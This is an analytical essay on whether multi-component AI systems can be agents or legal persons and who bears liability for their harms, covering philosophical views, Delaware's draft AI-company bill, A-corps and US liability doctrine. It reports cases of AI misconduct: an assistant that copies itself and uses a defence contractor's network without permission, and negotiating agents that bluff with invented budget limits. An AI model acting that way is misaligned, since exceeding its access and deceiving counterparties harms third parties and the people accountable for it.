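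Taylor also distinguishes original purposes, which people and animals have because things matter to them, from derivative purposes, which a thing has only through the people who use it. A computer calculates a payroll only in the derivative sense, and if somebody ran the same program to calculate pi, it would be calculating pi. Dai points out that this distinction does not depend on capability, so a much better computer would no more have a purpose of its own than the payroll machine does. Success at pursuing goals, which tests of AI systems measure, is therefore poor evidence of the agency that accountability requires.

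Dai argues that AI also fails on the less demanding, mechanistic view. A language model arguably faces morally significant choices and can judge between them. But writing that an action is better is not the same as taking it, so the model lacks the control that List and Pettit require. It does control its own text, but that would make it responsible only for particular passages, not for wider patterns of harm. There is also no obvious way to hold it to account. Retraining might look like a penalty, but the people doing it would first have to agree on how the model should behave.

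The objection about control is much weaker against a system with a payment component. When the purchasing system judges an order acceptable, money leaves the account. A year of such orders could also form a pattern of harm, for example by rewarding factories that skimp on safety. Joining components can therefore supply something that Dai found missing in a model that only writes.

Organisation doesn't so easily supply original purposes. The payroll example depends on the same program serving two ends, whereas nobody could redescribe the purchasing system as calculating pi while deliveries of valves arrive at the warehouse. This shows that the system has a definite goal, but not that the goal matters to it. Dai considers Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model revises its answers to fit written principles, and allows that it may approximate strong evaluation, but objects that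 people wrote the principles. People also get many of their ideals from others, so the objection has to be that nothing matters to the system, whatever the source of its principles.

Dai concedes that nobody can verify that an AI system lacks strong evaluation or original purpose, and recommends studying the people who build the system and how they settle their conflicting aims. In the valve case, that means asking who decided that no employee needed to see orders of this size. An investigator can answer that question without knowing whether anything matters to the planner.

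### A single, lasting subject

In December 2026 the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, published *The Rights Monster*. It distinguishes natural persons, who deserve rights because of what they are, from juristic persons such as companies, which have rights because that is convenient for everybody else. Hoel and Aguirre hold that a natural person must have a consciousness that is unified, lasts over time and includes strongly good or bad experiences. In their view, human personhood depends on one enduring subject who suffers or enjoys what happens, and an AI system should have to meet the same standard.

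They think the architecture of present neural networks makes artificial consciousness unlikely, but they don't rule it out. They also claim that a conscious AI system could still have the wrong kind of consciousness, and that the swarm-like nature of the newest systems makes this problem worse. The purchasing system illustrates this. On a busy day it might run twenty copies of the negotiator at once, each of which stops when its exchange of emails ends, and next month the planner may be a different model. Even if experiences occurred somewhere in the system, it would be hard to identify one subject who had them all year.

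Belrose (2026) argues in *AIs are not people* that AI can never be conscious, because software can be copied, reset and repeated endlessly, whereas an organism accumulates and forgets experiences in a way that nobody can reverse. The conclusion doesn't follow without a further premise. If somebody could restore a person from a backup, that would raise hard questions about her identity, but it wouldn't show that she had felt nothing before.

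A record of what happened is not an experience of it, so the shared memory that lasts while components come and go is a weak argument for AI personhood. A ship's log, for example, doesn't make the crew a single person. A defender could better argue that human personhood survives considerable disunity. The hero of *Memento* forgets what he is doing every few minutes, and nobody thinks he loses his rights as a result. Hoel and Aguirre can answer that he is still one man with one stream of experience at a time, which is more than anyone can confidently claim for twenty negotiators.

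Applying the standard is also difficult. *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness* (Naaman and Pasquale, 2026) argues that empirical tests can't settle whether a system is conscious, because somebody always has to interpret the results. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) is more optimistic because rival theories of consciousness often propose compatible indicators. If a system satisfied the indicators of most leading theories, there would be a fairly broad consensus for treating it as conscious. Many of these indicators also concern a system's architecture, which people design. The paper compares the task with judging whether an asylum seeker fears persecution, which officials must do without direct access to the person's mind. The comparison shows that institutions can act under uncertainty, but officials at least know that the asylum seeker has a mind.

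Even if Hoel and Aguirre are right, their argument is mainly about moral patients. If the purchasing system has no experiences, nothing can go well or badly for it, and the company wrongs nobody by switching it off. That conclusion doesn't follow from disunity alone. A system made of many brief conscious processes might not be one person, but it could contain many moral patients, just as a short-lived animal's pain counts. Anyone worried about the treatment of AI systems would therefore find a swarm more troubling.

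The argument shows very little about intentional agents. The system's entry about a valve shortage led to an order whether or not there was a subject who believed it. Promises and reputations require something that lasts, but reliable records and a stable policy can provide that without a stream of experience. Moral agency is the disputed case. If deserving blame requires the capacity to feel guilt, a system without experiences can't deserve it. List's conditions don't include guilt, so anyone who uses Hoel and Aguirre's argument to deny that a system is a moral agent has to defend that requirement separately.

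### Whether companies would still count

Velasquez accepts that companies fail his test, and Hakli and Mäkelä accept the same of theirs. Velasquez was writing about corporations, and his view still allows courts to treat them as if they had intentions. Dai's position is less settled. A company's purposes seem to derive from its founders and shareholders, much as the payroll computer's derive from its users, so Taylor's criterion would probably exclude companies. But Dai takes the test for responsibility from List and Pettit, who designed it to show that organised groups can pass.

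The enactivist conditions are hard to apply to collectives. A company recruits its own staff, goes bankrupt if it trades badly and decides whom to deal with, which makes it a better candidate for agency than a language model. But the law fixes much of its boundary, and its members can survive its bankruptcy. Barandiaran and Almendros don't seem to want to rule out collective agency altogether, since they say that crews and teams reach levels of agency that no single person could.

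Hoel and Aguirre deny only that companies are natural persons, and they cite a long tradition for doing so. Pope Innocent IV's commentary of 1250 is traditionally credited with the idea that a monastery is a *persona ficta*, which could hold rights, but not of the same kind as a human's, because it had no soul. *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* (Hoel, 2026) concludes that rights should stay with conscious human beings and the organisations they form. Those organisations may be no more conscious than the purchasing system, so Hoel and Aguirre need a different reason to refuse the system a company's status, and the reason they give is the danger of losing control of AI.

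*Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (Pasquale, Birhane and van Dijk, 2024) is less protective of companies. It draws on phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience, to argue that machines are not the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights. It then treats corporate rights as a warning, because they have weakened workers, consumers and voters. The argument is about rights, so a company could still be an agent, but the paper avoids the charge of holding AI systems to a standard it doesn't apply to companies.

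Anyone who counts companies as agents but excludes AI systems has to explain what the human members contribute. Barandiaran and Almendros suggest one answer when they warn that language automata remove people, and people's capacity for disobedience, from the sources of power. A purchasing clerk who learns about the locked fire exits can refuse to place the order, even if the company's rules permit it. The purchasing system can refuse too, but only if its developers or the company have made refusal possible.

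## The case for giving the system a legal identity of its own

Some lawyers would give the purchasing system a legal identity whether or not it has a mind. They usually start their argument from the responsibility gap, in which nobody is fully responsible for a harm.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. He held that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires knowing roughly what it will do. The maker of an ordinary machine knows this from the design, and the operator can learn it from the manual. But a machine that learns keeps changing its own rules after it leaves the factory. Eventually neither the maker nor the operator can predict its behaviour, and it would be unfair to blame either. Matthias did not expect society to give up such machines, so he thought it would have to face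 the gap.

In 2019 the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich defined a responsibility gap as a case in which a merely minimal agent brings something about, nobody is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. A merely minimal agent can pursue goals but can't be responsible for anything. The first condition excludes earthquakes, and the third excludes accidents for which a human would also have been blameless.

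### A gap with no faulty component

The valve order is a poor example of a gap, because few people would feel much moral anger at a buyer who wasted his employer's money. Suppose instead that the negotiator tells a small foundry that the company expects to take ten thousand pump housings in the spring. The foundry hires six people. The negotiator doesn't record this remark in the shared memory, because its instructions are to record only agreed terms. In February the market researcher finds a foundry that is 3% cheaper, and the planner cancels the order. The checker confirms that the contract allows the cancellation, and the first foundry goes bankrupt.

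A human buyer who had encouraged the foundry to hire and then dropped it to save 3% would deserve blame. Here, no component both had information about the encouragement and made the decision to cancel, and every component worked as specified. If no developer or employee could reasonably have foreseen the problem, the case meets all three parts of Himmelreich's definition.

That condition is hard to meet. A company that lets one component give assurances and another cancel orders should check whether the second has access to the assurances, and after one foundry has gone bankrupt, it has no excuse for failing to check. Matthias's argument is therefore stronger for new kinds of harm than for repeated ones. People can also foresee a kind of harm without predicting the details, as a dog's owner can foresee a bite without knowing whom the dog will bite. The law already uses this idea. *How Should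 the Law Treat Future AI Systems* points out that courts trace harm done by things without legal standing to somebody who has it, through product liability or no-fault liability for animals. Under these rules, the foundry can recover its losses even if nobody deserves blame.

### The ferry with its doors open

Organisations made up entirely of people can also leave blame unassigned. On 6 March 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The assistant bosun, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The chief officer, who had to make sure they were closed, left the car deck without seeing it done. The captain couldn't see the doors from the bridge and assumed they were closed because nobody had reported a problem. Captains had asked for warning lights on the bridge, but managers on shore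 had dismissed the idea.

A public inquiry blamed all three men, but it also found a "disease of sloppiness" throughout the company. Prosecutors charged the operator, P&O European Ferries, with manslaughter, but the case collapsed in 1990. English law at the time allowed a jury to convict a company only if someone senior enough to count as its directing mind was personally guilty, and the evidence against each such person was too weak. The court would not combine the faults of several people to establish the company's guilt.

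List and Pettit use the sinking to argue that blaming individuals can leave a shortfall that only blaming the group can make up. This is a good argument for holding groups responsible but a weaker one for creating new legal persons, because the ferry company was already a legal person and still escaped conviction. The law lacked a rule for treating faults spread across an organisation as the organisation's own. Parliament supplied one in 2007 by making it a crime for an organisation to cause a death through a gross failure in how it is managed. In the foundry's case, likewise, a legal identity for the purchasing system would not help much unless the law also specified how to combine what the negotiator said with what the planner did.

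### Somebody to sue

The practical case for a legal identity doesn't depend on blame. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a woman who lets an AI assistant speed up her home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults models from several other companies. Three months later, FBI agents tell her that her network has been using a defence contractor's access point without permission. Some of the models involved no longer exist, and no company admits to running the one that approved the connection.

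Anyone harmed by a system like this needs to know whom to sue, whether the defendant can pay, and what happened. Arbel and colleagues propose an "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run. It would have a public record of its owners, its own property, and a digital certificate that its AI components must present whenever they act for it. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) similarly argue in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* that a legal form gives responsibility and damages "a defined target".

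The valve supplier already has all of this, because it knows it is dealing with the pump company, which has assets and can produce the system's logs. A separate legal identity for the system might give the supplier a second defendant, but it might also leave the supplier with a poorer defendant in place of the company. The argument is much stronger for systems whose owners are hard to find, like the one on the home network. But a compulsory register linking each system to an owner would also solve that problem, without making the system a legal person.

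Arbel and colleagues reply that identifying the owner isn't enough, because owners can't watch everything a capable system does. Like Chai and Railton, they think the law could influence AI systems directly by taking away resources. But a fine on the purchasing system's own bank account would deter the system only if its planner tried to protect the account. A certificate also helps only when a component presents it, and an AI component breaking into another company's computers would have no reason to do so.

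### From electronic persons to companies run by software

Lawyers have discussed the idea for decades. In 1992 Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, who manages property for somebody else's benefit. He imagined an AI that first advises a human trustee, then makes decisions that the human merely approves, and finally replaces the human. One objection was that nobody could make an AI pay for its mistakes. Solum answered that the AI could be insured. Another objection, stronger in 1992 than it is now, was that a trustee needs judgement when something happens that the trust document didn't anticipate.

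In February 2017, a European Parliament resolution asked the European Commission to consider eventually giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. More than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter against the idea in 2018, arguing that it rested on an exaggerated view of what robots could do. Many critics also feared that manufacturers would use it to escape liability. The Commission never proposed such a status, and in 2020 the Parliament declared that AI systems did not need legal personality.

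In the United States, Shawn Bayern argued that company law already allowed software to control a limited liability company (LLC), a type of business whose owners, called members, can arrange its management almost as they like. A founder would set up an LLC, commit it in its operating agreement to follow a program's instructions, and then leave. The program would then in effect run a company with no members. Lynn LoPucki agreed in 2018 that this was possible and found it alarming, because such companies would suit criminals. Whether it works depends on the state, since some statutes dissolve an LLC that has no members. It wouldn't work with an ordinary Delaware corporation, because its directors must be natural persons.

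Software can manage a business without a legal identity of its own. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026, where an AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the staff.

### Delaware's proposal

Delaware, the legal home of more than two thirds of the Fortune 500, is considering a type of company designed for AI management. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June 2026, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC) and let businesses try it under state supervision. Quinn reported on 19 November 2026 that nobody had yet introduced the draft in the legislature. Spotlight Delaware, a local news outlet, expects that to happen in 2027.

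The people who have made the public case for the bill have an interest in it. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, who co-wrote the article in Fortune, is Delaware's Secretary of State. She or her deputy would run the programme, and she would chair the committee that admits companies and decide how much capital each AIC needs. Her co-author, John Nay, is chief executive of Norm Ai, a firm that sells AI compliance software and leads the partnership developing the rules. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* drew attention to this. The state would benefit too. According to Spotlight Delaware, company taxes and fees provide about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez has mentioned the income that a new type of company could produce. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, but they are a reason to check their description of the bill against its text.

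An AIC has a single owner, its member, which puts in the money and chooses an "AI agent" as manager to run the business. The AIC is legally distinct from its member and can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The bill therefore gives a legal identity to the company rather than to an AI system, and the member can replace the software that manages the company without creating a new one. Nay also co-wrote *The Phantom Agent*, which proposes that courts attribute AI conduct to existing legal persons. The two positions are compatible because the bill attributes the manager's acts to a company.

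The bill does give the AI system a small legal role of its own. It describes the manager as "an agent of the AIC", although under the Restatement comment that Kolt cites, a computer program cannot be an agent at common law. The bill also makes the operating agreement binding on the AI agent. On Hiebaum's view, anything that can have a duty is a legal person. This clause might therefore make the AI agent a legal person by accident, though on Kurki's view it falls far short of that.

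The draft allows only the member to start a lawsuit in the AIC's name, so the manager has less power than some of the bill's supporters suggest. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that the company can sue at the AI agent's direction, and the bill's main drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that AI agents could file lawsuits.

### Capital, records and time limits

The member must keep the AIC "adequately capitalized". This means that the AIC can stay in business, has enough capital for the kind of business it does, and can pay its debts as they fall due. It must also pass two numerical tests:

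total assets > total liabilities + minimum capital amount

cash and cash equivalents ≥ minimum capital amount

Suppose the minimum is $50,000, and a purchasing AIC has $150,000 in cash and debts of $40,000. It passes, because its cash is more than the $90,000 total of its debts and the minimum. It then orders $80,000 worth of useless valves, pays a deposit of $20,000 and owes the other $60,000. It now has $130,000 in cash and $5,000 worth of scrap brass, and it owes $100,000. Its assets of $135,000 are less than the threshold, which is now $150,000, so the member has to pay in a little over $15,000.

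The manager must document every action in a signed record. The participating company must keep its test records for two years after it leaves the programme, and the bill defines "record" to include all of the AI agent's inputs and outputs. In the valve case, this would preserve the notice about the factory and the mistaken entry in the shared memory, making the error fairly easy to trace. The public would see little of this material, since records that participants give to the state are exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law.

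The programme would last 30 months, and each company would have to finish its test within 24. AICs could not do banking, and they could test their service only with "counterparties", which the bill defines as organisations. An AIC could therefore buy valves from a manufacturer but not sell pumps to individual gardeners. Before dealing with anyone, it would have to disclose that the test is temporary and that the state does not endorse it.

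### Whether the purchasing system would qualify

The bill defines an AI agent as a "software system" that perceives its environment, makes autonomous decisions and acts "to implement specific, predetermined goals without routine human supervision or intervention". The definition doesn't require the system to be a single model. People ordinarily call six connected programs a system, and the payment component doesn't have to contain any AI as long as the whole system meets the definition.

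In practice, the member would decide what counts as part of the system, because it chooses the manager and has to summarise the manager's "structure, abilities, and training" in the operating agreement. It can change the system freely as long as the summary stays correct. A vague summary, such as "several language models that plan and negotiate purchases", would stay correct even if every component were replaced. The member could also leave a component out of the summary. If the pump company rented its market researcher from another firm and didn't list it, the false entry about valves would count as bad information from outside.

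The phrase "specific, predetermined goals" is harder to apply. The company decided in advance that it wanted parts in stock at low prices, but the system only later formed the goal of building up a reserve of brass valves. If courts read the phrase loosely, almost any system with instructions will qualify. If they read it strictly, a system that starts pursuing something its owner never intended will stop being an AI agent under the bill, just when a court most needs rules for it. The AIC would then arguably have no manager, and the member would have to run the business until it chose another.

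The wording about human supervision could also make a system ineligible because the company using it took a sensible precaution. Suppose that after the valve incident the pump company asks an employee to approve every order. This is routine human supervision, so the system might no longer be eligible to manage an AIC.

### Whose contract it is

The bill does not specify when the AI agent's signature binds the AIC. Since the manager is an agent of the AIC and ordinary law fills the gaps, the usual rules of agency would apply. A contract binds the AIC if the manager had actual authority, because the AIC had permitted such contracts, or apparent authority, because the AIC had led the other side to reasonably believe it had permitted them.

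*Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, in the newsletter The Innovation Attorney, claims that a contract would bind an AIC only if the agent's compliance system could prove that the agent had authority. The draft contains no such rule. The newsletter later says that apparent authority would probably protect a supplier who couldn't have known about an internal limit.

Suppose the pump company has put its purchasing into an AIC and named the whole six-component system as manager. The negotiator's email is then the manager's act, and the AIC owes the supplier for the valves even though the planner chose them. If the company has named only the planner, the negotiator's position is less clear. Under the bill, an AI agent counts as a "person" only in the role of manager, so the negotiator would have trouble qualifying as a sub-agent. A court could treat it as the planner's tool, like a fax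 machine. The supplier would probably win either way, but it would have to argue about an operating agreement it may never have seen.

The supplier also has to check the AIC's public filings, which include a statement of the company's purpose, because the bill treats outsiders as knowing what the filings contain. If the purpose is to buy parts for garden pumps, a supplier who sells the AIC four thousand valves is fairly safe, even if the valves don't fit, but a supplier who sells it something unrelated to pumps, such as a yacht, is not.

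The A-corp would settle the matter technically. Its AI manager could give the negotiator a digital token that permits purchases up to, say, $5,000, and the supplier's software would check the token before accepting an order. Any act under the token would be the A-corp's own, and the A-corp could not claim that one of its components had exceeded its role. For contracts, this works much better than anything in the Delaware draft, because the supplier doesn't need to know how many components there are or which one is writing. It helps less with the foundry, which relied on an encouraging remark, because somebody would have to decide whether a remark needs a token.

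Neither scheme fully solves the problem of the ferry, where the fault lay in a combination of several people's acts and omissions. The bill partly addresses the problem with presumptions about what an AI agent knows and intends.

### Recognising a person instead of creating one

Everything so far concerns companies, which lawyers call fictional persons. According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems*, the law creates fictional persons and can abolish them, but it only recognises natural persons, who exist regardless of the law. When a country makes a river a legal person, that person is, strictly speaking, an organisation of people with rights and duties concerning the river. An AIC would relate to its software in much the same way.

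The paper uses "legal identity" to mean recognition as a natural person. The term comes from the United Nations, which uses it for the basic facts about an individual that a civil registry records, such as name and date and place of birth. Legal identity brings basic rights, including the rights to life and due process and freedom from slavery. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez also write of giving an autonomous system "a recognizable legal identity", but they mean a company.

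The paper tentatively favours legal recognition for some advanced future AI systems, though it considers the law's present treatment of AI systems as objects adequate for those of 2025. It argues from coherence, the requirement that the law make sense as a whole. If people come to live with humanlike robots and want to marry them or free them from their owners, property law will give contradictory results, and company law won't fit much better.

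The purchasing system is a bad candidate for this status. If it had a right to life, the pump company might need a court's permission to switch it off. It has no obvious date of birth, since engineers have replaced its components at different times, and nobody could say which of twenty copies of the negotiator running at once should hold the certificate. The paper limits its proposal to systems that are "suitably individuated", which excludes most of what businesses use today. Recognition also makes sense only if there is already somebody to recognise, so it depends on answers to questions about minds and agency that a company form can avoid.

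### Whether the new company is a shield

Critics of the Delaware bill fear that owners will take the profits and leave the losses with a company that can't pay. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that House Oversight Committee chair James Comer wrote to Delaware's governor about this on 26 October. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, called the protection for owners too generous and poorly justified.

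The pump company could already get similar protection by putting its purchasing system into an ordinary LLC. The bill is stricter in some ways, because it requires minimum capital and an LLC usually doesn't. The member of an AIC is also liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a "willful violation of law", which the bill defines to include conduct the member merely should have known was of a prohibited kind. The member is liable too if it allowed business it should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose. And it remains liable for its own misconduct under other laws, so the pump company could still face a claim for carelessly connecting its components.

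The bill is more generous in another way. If the AIC had enough capital when the harm occurred, nobody can hold the member liable on the ground that the AIC was the member's instrument or agent. These are two of the main arguments creditors use to hold an owner liable when a company can't pay.

How much this protects the member depends on two clauses that conflict. The first obliges the member to add whatever money is needed to keep the AIC adequately capitalized, and creditors can enforce that obligation. The second provides that the member does not owe the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" merely because it is the member. Suppose a purchasing AIC with $200,000 in assets and no debts tells a haulier to overload a lorry, and the lorry injures a cyclist, to whom the AIC then owes $2 million. With a minimum capital of $50,000, the first clause would require the member to pay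 in more than $1.85 million, so the member would have hardly any protection. If a court gave priority to the second clause, the cyclist would get at most $200,000.

Arbel and colleagues, who would give the owners of A-corps limited liability, reply that this is different from no liability. The owners can lose everything they have invested, and courts can already hold them personally liable in many cases where they could have prevented the harm. Where they could not have prevented it, making them pay would deter nothing and might be unfair. Limited liability would also encourage people to use the registered form instead of running anonymous systems. Arbel and colleagues would accept unlimited liability if experience showed it was necessary.

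The point about deterrence is only partly right, because an owner who can't prevent a particular mistake can still decide how much work to give the system, or whether to use it at all. The economist Steven Shavell showed that making people pay for harm regardless of fault discourages them from doing too much of a risky activity, even when they are already as careful as they should be. The pump company has a reason to keep its system away from lorries if it must pay for every injury the system causes, but limited liability weakens that reason.

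The shield is easier to justify for the valve supplier's claims than for the cyclist's. The supplier has been warned that it is dealing with a test company, and it can ask for payment in advance or a guarantee from the pump company. The cyclist never agreed to deal with anyone. The bill calls for applicants to describe the risks to people like her, but it sets aside no money for them, and it generally requires the AIC to cover the member's legal costs out of the same funds that would pay her claim. Compulsory insurance would be the obvious remedy, as it is for drivers. The bill allows an AIC to buy insurance for liability connected with the member's role, but doesn't require it.

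## The case for attributing everything the system does to people and companies

Other lawyers would give the purchasing system no legal identity and treat its actions as those of the pump company, or of someone who built or supplied part of it. The injured cyclist could then claim against a business with a warehouse and an insurer. Gervais and Nay defend this approach and class AI systems as non-personal agents, whose conduct is legally attributed to a principal.

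Their argument separates three layers of legal question:

- Status: is the system a legal person, with rights and duties of its own?
- Attribution: whose act was it, and should a court treat it as intentional for the purposes of this claim?
- Governance: who pays, who has to insure, and what records must they keep?

On this view, a court can decide that the valve order was the pump company's act, and a legislature can require the company to insure against such orders, without either treating the system as a person.

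### Intention without a mind

Nobody at the pump company intended to buy valves, which seems to be a problem for attributing intentional acts to people and companies. Gervais and Nay reply that courts don't need to find that anyone actually had the intention. In Lucy v. Zehmer (1954), a Virginia landowner signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because the buyer could reasonably take his words and conduct seriously.

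Intent also helps criminal courts decide how much blame somebody deserves, and people who do harm deliberately face wider liability. A court can treat conduct as intentional for one of these purposes and not for another, so Velasquez's distinction between real and as-if intentions matters little here.

Gervais and Nay propose five factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional:

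- Autonomy and initiative: how far the conduct went beyond anything a person specified. Nobody had mentioned valves to the purchasing system.
- Goal persistence: whether the system keeps pursuing an aim and changes its methods when something blocks it.
- Inducement of reliance: whether its design predictably leads people to trust it.
- Opacity: whether anybody can reconstruct why it acted as it did.
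- Deployment context: how risky the field is and how vulnerable the people in it are. The threshold is lower for a system that talks to children than for one that emails valve manufacturers.

The factors have no fixed weights, so two judges could apply them to the same order and disagree. They also give different results for a component and for the whole system. In the foundry's case, the negotiator induced the reliance and the planner pursued the low price, so the case for intention is much stronger if the court considers them together.

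Two experiments support the factors. In the first, an AI agent had to build a small web server while software it needed went missing, files became locked and settings became corrupted. In fifty trials it never switched to a different task, even when it gave up. In the second, pairs of agents negotiated a hundred software licences and made up budget ceilings and cost constraints that were not in their instructions.

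The first result is unsurprising, because an agent with one clearly defined task has little reason to choose another. A person also needs to check the evaluation, since the AI program Claude Code designed and ran the experiments and did the preliminary assessment. The bluffing matters more, because it affects what companies can claim not to have expected. For example, a pump company that lets software negotiate can hardly claim it didn't expect the software to exaggerate.

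Gervais and Nay reject the objection that a system with legally recognised intentions is in effect a legal person, because the consequences fall on somebody else. When an American appeals court held in 2024 that TikTok's recommendations were TikTok's own expressive conduct, the algorithm acquired no rights or debts.

This position is compatible in form with Delaware's bill, which John Nay also supports, but their purposes are harder to reconcile. Gervais and Nay warn that AI personhood could help people evade responsibility and shift blame away from those who keep control. An accident victim who found that an AI-run company had no money would have much the same complaint. Whether Nay's two positions are consistent in practice therefore depends on whether the owner has to keep adding money to the company.

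### What three claimants could recover

The legal tools Gervais and Nay rely on already exist. The table gives the likely position of three claimants under American law, assuming the pump company has not put its purchasing into a separate company.

| | Valve supplier | Foundry that hired six people | Injured cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Strong | Uncertain | None |
| Employer's liability | Not needed | Possible | Strong, if courts treat the system like an employee |
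| Product liability | None | None | Possible, against the developers |
| Negligence | Not needed | Difficult | Strong, if the company failed to test or supervise |

The valve supplier has the easiest case. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which most states have adopted, and the federal E-SIGN Act both recognise contracts that "electronic agents" make without human review. The necessary intention comes from the company's decision to use the system for purchasing. The contract is the pump company's whether the electronic agent is the negotiator or all six components. Even if the company never authorised useless valves, the supplier could reasonably believe that the order was genuine, because the company had given the negotiator a company email address and paid for earlier orders.

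Gervais and Nay add that more autonomy usually moves risk towards the principal, who chose to delegate and knows more about the system than the supplier does. The company therefore can't rely on the tempting excuse that the AI went too far by itself.

The foundry's claim is harder. American courts sometimes enforce a promise that someone reasonably relied on, even without a contract. In Hoffman v. Red Owl Stores (1965), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a claim by a baker who had sold his bakery because a supermarket chain assured him it would set him up with a store. The pump company might well win by replying that it only said it expected to buy the housings, and that the contract allowed it to cancel. Attribution puts the foundry in the same position as if it had dealt with a human buyer, who could also have used that wording to avoid liability.

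Attribution does help when one component gave the encouragement and another cancelled. The English court in the ferry case refused to combine several people's faults, but Gervais and Nay note that American courts have sometimes combined what different employees know. In 1987 an appeals court upheld the Bank of New England's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals, after the trial judge told jurors that the bank knew everything its employees collectively knew. If a court combined the knowledge of components in the same way, it would treat the pump company as having known about the encouragement when it cancelled. But combined knowledge doesn't establish a bad motive, so the foundry would still struggle to prove fraud.

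For the cyclist, the most useful doctrine is an employer's liability for employees, which lawyers call *respondeat superior*. An employer must pay for wrongs that employees commit while doing assigned work, however carefully it chose and supervised them. Gervais and Nay suggest that an AI system's instructions could define its assigned work. A broad instruction to get parts delivered by Friday would then cover the system's message telling the haulier to overload the lorry. The doctrine requires the employee to have done something wrong, so a court would need a standard of carelessness for software, perhaps based on what a competent human buyer would have done.

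Product liability applies to the developers. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, explain that an injured person can claim against any business in the supply chain for a defect in a product's design, manufacture or warnings, usually without proving carelessness. This doesn't help the supplier or the foundry, because product liability generally excludes purely financial losses. The cyclist would have to show that the software was a product, since courts have traditionally treated software as information or a service. That is changing for consumer chatbots, and in a 2025 case about a fourteen-year-old's suicide, a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss product liability claims against Character.AI. But a system that a contractor assembled for one pump company looks more like a service than a mass-market chatbot does.

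Negligence concerns the pump company's own carelessness. It might have chosen a planner without checking its record (negligent selection) or failed to watch what the system was doing (negligent supervision). Gabison and Xian think that when one AI agent recruits another to do part of a job, the human principal's fault is more likely to be poor supervision than poor selection. They also expect the required supervision to depend on the stakes, so an agent that orders materials for a public library needs more supervision than one that books a holiday. If a system is too opaque for anyone to find the mistake, a court may infer carelessness from the accident itself.

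### Where agency law strains

Agency law is useful for identifying the problems that delegation creates. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which platforms the agent may use, when it should ask permission, or whether it may pass work to other agents. Lawyers have long dealt with the same questions about human agents under the headings of authority, information, loyalty and delegation.

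The usual remedies transfer less well to AI systems. Principals control human agents by rewarding them, monitoring them and taking legal action against them. Kolt argues that these methods might fail with systems that make decisions nobody can interpret, at a speed and scale no human can match. For example, a purchasing manager can read a human buyer's emails, but not everything that twenty copies of the negotiator write in a morning.

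So agency law protects outsiders from a principal's excuses better than it protects the principal from its agent. The pump company has to honour the valve contract, as it would if an employee had signed it, but it can't deter the planner by threatening to dismiss it, or sue it for disloyalty. Outsiders also lose a claim they might have against a human buyer, who may have to compensate the seller himself if he exceeds his authority and the company isn't bound. If the purchasing system ordered a yacht and a court held that the company had never appeared to authorise it, the dealer could not recover its loss from the software.

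### Components from several suppliers

Suppose the planner and the market researcher come from different developers, and a contractor connected them. Gabison and Xian think holding only the coordinating component's provider liable would give the other providers no incentive to improve. If the planner's developer always paid, the market researcher's developer could let it keep recording factory closures as shortages.

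A court could divide the damages according to each party's contribution to the harm. Suppose the cyclist's injuries cost $2 million, and the court assigns 50% of the responsibility to the planner's developer, 30% to the contractor and 20% to the pump company. If the contractor is bankrupt, the cyclist recovers only $1.4 million. Under joint and several liability, she can claim the full $2 million from the pump company. The company can then try to recover $1 million from the developer, but it may still end up paying $1 million when its own share was $400,000.

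Gabison and Xian report that courts prefer not to estimate each party's share of responsibility, because doing so is complicated, and use joint and several liability when they can't separate the causes. A system whose components constantly revise one another's work is a good candidate for this treatment. Joint and several liability helps the cyclist, who no longer needs to find the faulty component, but is hard on a small company that bought a planner it couldn't inspect. Gabison and Xian advise the businesses to settle their shares by contract in advance. They also expect AI providers to resist liability for uses they can't foresee, so the contract may leave a pump company with little bargaining power to bear the whole loss. If cascading failures hurt outsiders too often, courts might eventually treat multi-component systems as a dangerous activity, like handling dynamite, and impose strict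 liability.

The analysis covers systems of up to a few tens of agents. In a system with thousands of agents, the list of possible defendants could become as hard to work through as the logs.

### Statutes that deny AI legal personhood

Some American states have ruled out the alternative of treating AI as a legal person. Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) denies personhood to AI, non-human animals, inanimate objects and environmental features. It preserves the status of companies and other organisations that Idaho law recognised before July 2022.

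Utah's ban is more detailed. The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars governmental entities from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI, and also in plants, the weather and astronomical objects. Under the definitions in the Utah Code (2026), the ban binds courts as well as the legislature. It probably matters more for courts, since the legislature could repeal the statute. The Utah Code (2024) defines legal personhood to include the rights and obligations of legal persons other than individuals, so a judge can't avoid the ban by comparing an AI system to a company.

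Neither statute obviously prevents software from managing a company, because the company would be the legal person. The bans also don't settle who should pay when a system causes harm, since they are as consistent with a rule that leaves the cyclist uncompensated as with attributing the system's actions to people.

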